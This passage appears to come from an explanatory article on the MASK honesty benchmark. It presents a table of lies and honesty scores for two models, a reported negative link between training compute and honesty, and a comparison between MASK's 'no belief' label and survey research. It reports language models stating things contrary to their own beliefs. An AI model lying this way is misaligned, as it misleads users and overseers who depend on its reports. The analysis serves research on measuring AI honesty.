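| Claims with an identifiable belief | 90 | 50 |
| Lies | 45 | 25 |
| Honesty score | 55% | 75% |
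| Lies as a share of identifiable beliefs | 50% | 50% |

The erratic model gets a much better score, although both models lie about half of the beliefs researchers can identify. In MASK's results for 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, models trained with more computing power tended to have lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of about −0.6. Larger models also pass the consistency checks more often, so researchers can identify more of their beliefs and catch more lies, which may explain part of the trend.

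MASK's "no belief" results are not a reliable count of the beliefs models lack. Many of Converse's respondents would have received the same label if he had asked them five times about electric power and housing, but some may have had views that the question measured badly, as Achen thought. The label would still be a good reason not to call them liars for answering yes to one interviewer and no to the next.
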